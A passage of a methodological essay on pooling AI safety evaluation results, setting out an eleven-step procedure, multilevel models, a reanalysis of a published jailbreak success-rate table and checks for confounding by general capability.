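2. Fix the inclusion rule before looking at the rates. Choosing studies by their results can create agreement, as with the three chatbot studies near 10%. Brini and Leung recommend registering the plan publicly and reporting every departure from it. Reviewers who already know the main results should say so and show the pooled rate under other reasonable rules.

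3. Obtain the record of every request, response and verdict. Totals don't reveal whether two evaluations failed on the same requests. Nguyen and colleagues would also keep failed calls, retries and outputs that the judge couldn't score, and leaving these out can change the denominator. A reviewer who has only totals can still fit the model in step 7, but with less information about overlaps.

4. Score all the saved responses again with one validated judge. Rescoring removes the differences between judges. Validation means comparing the judge with people on the same kinds of responses. If the procedure picks one response out of several, the comparison should cover that choice too. If the responses no longer exist, pool only rates that come from the same judge and instructions.

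5. Correct for the judge's errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Tests of agreement can't detect a bias that all the rates share. Without human labels, report the share of outputs the judge flagged, and show what the harm rate would be under several plausible false positive rates.

6. List which evaluations share prompts, judges, models or staff, because shared errors reduce the effective number of evaluations. If a paper doesn't name its prompts or judge, assume an overlap and check whether the conclusion depends on it.

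7. Fit a multilevel model, which estimates how much of the variation comes from each part of the method. Three or four evaluations are too few for this, and a plain list of their results is more honest.

8. Report τ and a prediction interval next to the pooled rate. Brini and Leung recommend the interval for ten or more studies, and a version based on resampling for fewer. For the confidence interval they prefer the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method, which allows for uncertainty in τ. With the six evaluations that ranged from 3% to 41%, it widens the interval around the 13.1% average from 6–25% to 5–31%.

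9. Test for too little variation as well as too much. Compare the results with sampling error and with the spread that the differences in method should cause. If nobody has measured that spread for the system, give the answer for several values.

10. Leave out one judge or one family of prompts at a time and repeat the analysis. A pooled rate that moves a lot depends on whatever was left out. If every evaluation used the same judge, have a different judge rescore a sample.

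11. Decline to pool if the estimands differ, and publish the separate rates with their definitions. Differences that a paper doesn't mention often come to light only in steps 3 to 6, so this decision may come late.

A high I² is not a reason to decline to pool results. Brini and Leung say it is a misunderstanding to use I² to decide whether to pool, and they would pool trials of remote care for diabetes and for lung disease if the broad question is useful. A hospital manager, for example, may well want to know whether remote care helps on average. But probably no one needs the average of a rate of non-refusals and a rate of usable instructions.

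### The multilevel model and partial pooling

Suppose evaluation *i* finds aᵢ harmful outputs in nᵢ cases. The model is

aᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + system + prompt set + judge + evaluation

Here μ is the average log-odds, and the other four terms raise or lower it. Evaluations of the same system share a system effect, those with the same judge share a judge effect, and so on. The evaluation effect covers whatever the other three don't explain. Each kind of effect follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance, so this is the varying-rate model with uᵢ split into four parts.

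Splitting the variance allows more specific predictions. For the same system and judge but a new prompt set, the relevant τ² is the prompt-set variance plus the evaluation variance. If the judge is also new, τ² includes the judge variance too. But the model can estimate these variances separately only if the evaluations share systems, judges and prompt sets in different combinations. If every team tests its own system with its own judge, no analysis can separate the system effect from the judge effect.

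The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework, based on a similar idea, for assessing the reliability of automated judges while answering the main research question.

The model also gives a new estimate for each evaluation, by moving its result toward the average. This is called partial pooling, because it lies between treating the evaluations as unrelated and treating them as identical. In the simplest case, the new log-odds are

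w × own result + (1 − w) × average, with w = τ² / (τ² + v)

where v is the evaluation's sampling variance. Take the τ of 0.96 and the average of 13.1% from the six evaluations. A team that finds 1 harmful output in 20 cases has a rate of 5%, which the formula raises to 8.4%. A team that finds 10 in 200 also has 5%, but its estimate rises only to 5.5% because its own result is more reliable.

Partial pooling therefore makes evaluations look more alike than their raw counts do, so step 9 should use the raw counts. The size of this effect depends on the estimate of τ. If τ were fixed at 0.1 instead of 0.96, the estimate for the team with 10 in 200 would rise to 12.1%, and most of the disagreement between the estimates would vanish.

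### What HiBayES and NIST recommend

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the AI Security Institute's framework for models of this kind. The framework is Bayesian, so the analyst states in advance how plausible different values of μ and the variances are (the prior), then uses the data to update these beliefs (the posterior).

The workflow has five steps. The analyst first specifies the model and checks that the prior implies sensible results, then estimates the model with an algorithm that draws thousands of plausible parameter values. Next, the analyst checks that independent runs of the algorithm agree and summarizes the posterior with 95% intervals. If needed, the analyst then compares rival models by how well they are expected to predict new data.

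In one of their examples, the raw average mostly reflects the largest benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The multilevel model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domain scores, with a wide interval.

Luettgau and colleagues also warn that the binomial model fits badly when an AI agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. They recommend a beta-binomial model in that case, which gives each task its own success rate. Harm rates can vary just as much from request to request.

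They argue that partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this by comparing four methods. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resamples whole groups. The study also notes that AI evaluations still rarely use such models.

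Before using HiBayES to study agreement, I would widen its prior for the spread between domains. In the first two examples, that prior puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 in log-odds. Data from thousands of questions can override it, but a few evaluations of 200 cases may not, and changing only the wording of a judge's instructions gave DeepSeek V3 a spread of 0.46. A prior about ten times as wide would be safer, and the reviewer should try several priors.

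The other problem is the rule that two systems perform equivalently if one system's interval lies inside the other's. A system with 2 harmful outputs in 20 has an interval of roughly 1–32%, which contains the 6–15% interval of a system with 20 in 200. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first could easily produce harmful outputs twice as often. A better method is to choose the largest difference that would not matter and calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller than that.

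NIST's guidance is less tied to one method. NIST sees no single formula that suits every evaluation, and it asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which include the model above. According to NIST's summary, the mixed models gave similar estimates for the wider universe of questions, with narrower intervals. The mixed models need more assumptions, but the analyst can check some of these against the data.

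Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on both a reasoning task with small tables and one with logical arguments. Despite the matching averages, they were more consistent on any one question in the table task than in the argument task, but their performance varied more from question to question.

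For reviewers who prefer to avoid priors, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers non-Bayesian tools for small evaluations, though it describes Bayesian methods as more principled when there are few cases.

### Reanalyzing one published table

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models. The average success rate was 68.3% under keyword matching, 20.0% under the trained classifier and 26.8% under the rubric judge. Pooling all 72 published rates gives 38.4%, which isn't close to any of the three averages. Keyword matching and the rubric also measure different things, so if we want to know how often a model gives a specific, convincing answer, we should pool only the rubric's results.

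The inclusion rule also affects the pooled rate. Counting the table's row for unaltered requests as a ninth attack lowers the rate to 34.9%.

The table has one rate for every combination of judge, attack and model, so an analysis of variance can divide the spread exactly. I used plain percentages because three judges and three models are too few for estimating variances reliably with a multilevel model.

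| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Judging procedure | 37.8% |
| Attack | 13.2% |
| Model | 13.0% |
| Judging procedure and attack together | 21.3% |
| Attack and model together | 6.5% |
| Judging procedure and model together | 2.9% |
| All three together | 5.3% |

The judging procedure by itself accounts for more of the total than the attack and the model combined. All the rows that involve it add up to 67%. Sampling error from using only 50 requests contributes at most about 2 percentage points, spread over all the rows.

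The 21.3% means the judging procedures disagree about which attacks work. Part of the reason may be that four attacks gave the judge one final response per request and four gave it several to choose from. The attacks with several responses averaged higher than the others under keyword matching (84% against 52%) and the classifier (33% against 7%), but slightly lower under the rubric (25% against 29%). Nguyen and colleagues note that a fair comparison of judges requires them to score the same saved responses. The "judge" share in the table also includes the effect of how each procedure chose among several responses.

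Leaving out one item at a time gives a similar picture:

| Left out | Range of the pooled rate |
|---|---|
| One attack | 36.2–42.4% |
| One model | 30.7–46.0% |
| One judging procedure | 23.4–47.6% |

The classifier and the rubric give similar average rates, 20.0% and 26.8%, but they agree poorly on individual pairs of attack and model. Across the 24 pairs, their rates differ by an average of 29 points and have a correlation of −0.17, which rises only to 0.11 when the translation attacks are excluded.

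The list of overlaps also shows a problem with Qwen3-30B, the rubric judge, which wrote the persuasive prompts for one attack and guided the search in another. The persuasion attack on Vicuna succeeded on all 50 requests with an average score of exactly 1, so the judge must have given every selected answer top marks for both specificity and persuasiveness. This judge gave very high or very low marks to most answers under the other attacks too, so the perfect score may mean little, but someone should read those 50 answers. Without the two attacks that used Qwen3-30B, the rubric average falls from 26.8% to 23.6%.

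Nobody has checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting, so its rates can't be corrected for error and are best described as flagged rates:

| Model | Average of eight attacks | Lowest to highest | τ across attacks (points) | Prediction interval for a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 10% | 0–30% | 11 | 0–55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0–50% | 19 | 0–86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 47% | 6–100% | 28 | 0–100% |

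The prediction intervals use the arcsine transformation and are cut off at 0% and 100%. They are rough because there are only eight attacks and their budgets differ so much, but they show that the averages are almost useless for predicting how well a new attack would do.

The order of the models is more stable. Llama 2 has the lowest average and Vicuna the highest under all three judging procedures, whichever single attack we leave out. A reviewer can report that order for these attacks and requests, along with the rates for each judge, but I would not report a pooled rate.

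### Checking for general capability

Safety evaluations may also agree because they all partly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a check for this in *Safetywashing*. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on a set of capability benchmarks, then combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture the largest differences between models. Then they calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

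The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Resistance to jailbreaks had correlations from −28% to −43%, so the more capable models were somewhat easier to attack. Ren and colleagues discuss one possible reason, that jailbreaks test rare cases instead of average performance, but they warn against relying on such arguments without measuring the correlation.

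These correlations date from 2024, and later work finds mostly weak links. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol has the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but its harm score is barely better than that of Kimi-K2.6, whose capability score is 1.06 points lower.

The choice of models can change the correlation between safety benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks of AI agents. Safety scores on two of them had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models. In a quarter of randomly chosen sets of seven, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

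The same study found a correlation of +0.08 between capability and jailbreak safety among 21 models, and +0.34 among 41. After adjusting for capability, resistance to harmful agent tasks still correlated at +0.72 with jailbreak safety. Capability, which the study measured as knowledge of facts and science, doesn't seem to explain that agreement. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

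Differences between group averages can also create a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, and attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47). After subtracting each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation came from differences between models and between languages, which may differ in many ways besides ability.

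In a multilevel model, the reviewer can add each system's capability score as a predictor. If the variance between systems then falls sharply, the harm rates mostly follow capability, and the pooled rate depends on which generation of models the reviewer included. The reviewer should then report the capability level the rate applies to. Nguyen and colleagues' table can't support this check because it covers only three models, and unrelated rankings of three models by capability and harm rate would match or exactly reverse each other a third of the time. The reviewer can also check how the evaluations score failed attempts. Wang and colleagues note that one of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can get a good score by failing.

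### Objections

Safety often depends on the worst case, which an average doesn't show. Under the rubric, the average success rate against Llama 2 is 10%, but the best attack reached 30%. An attacker who tried all eight attacks would succeed on at least 30% of the requests and at most 80%, the sum of the eight rates. Only the request-level records could narrow that range.

I think this objection is right whenever a decision depends on whether some attack works at all. The reviewer should then choose the worst case as the estimand in step 1. An average is still useful for other questions, such as how many harmful answers a service gives its ordinary users.

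A more practical objection is that evaluators rarely release response-level data, though some do. Wang and colleagues published logs that let others repeat their analysis without rerunning the models. The *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, so any team that uses Inspect already has suitable records.

Evaluators have good reason not to publish dangerous answers, but they can share a table of request numbers and verdicts, which contains no answers and is enough to fit the model and find shared failures. Rescoring requires the text of the answers, but the team that holds it could run the reviewer's judge and send back only the verdicts. If the team refuses, the review can still report its rate separately and name the judge it used.

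Finally, strict rules may leave almost nothing to pool. Brini and Leung note that requiring perfect similarity would make meta-analysis impossible. The procedure doesn't require it. Evaluations with different prompts can share an estimand if all the prompts come from the kind of requests the reviewer cares about, and the multilevel model is designed for such differences.

The procedure is of little use with very few judges. With three, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges runs from about half the estimate to six times it. For many safety questions today, a careful reviewer may end up with two or three comparable evaluations and a longer list of rates that shouldn't be pooled. Publishing that list with its definitions would at least let the next team choose a definition, a prompt set and a judge that match an existing evaluation.
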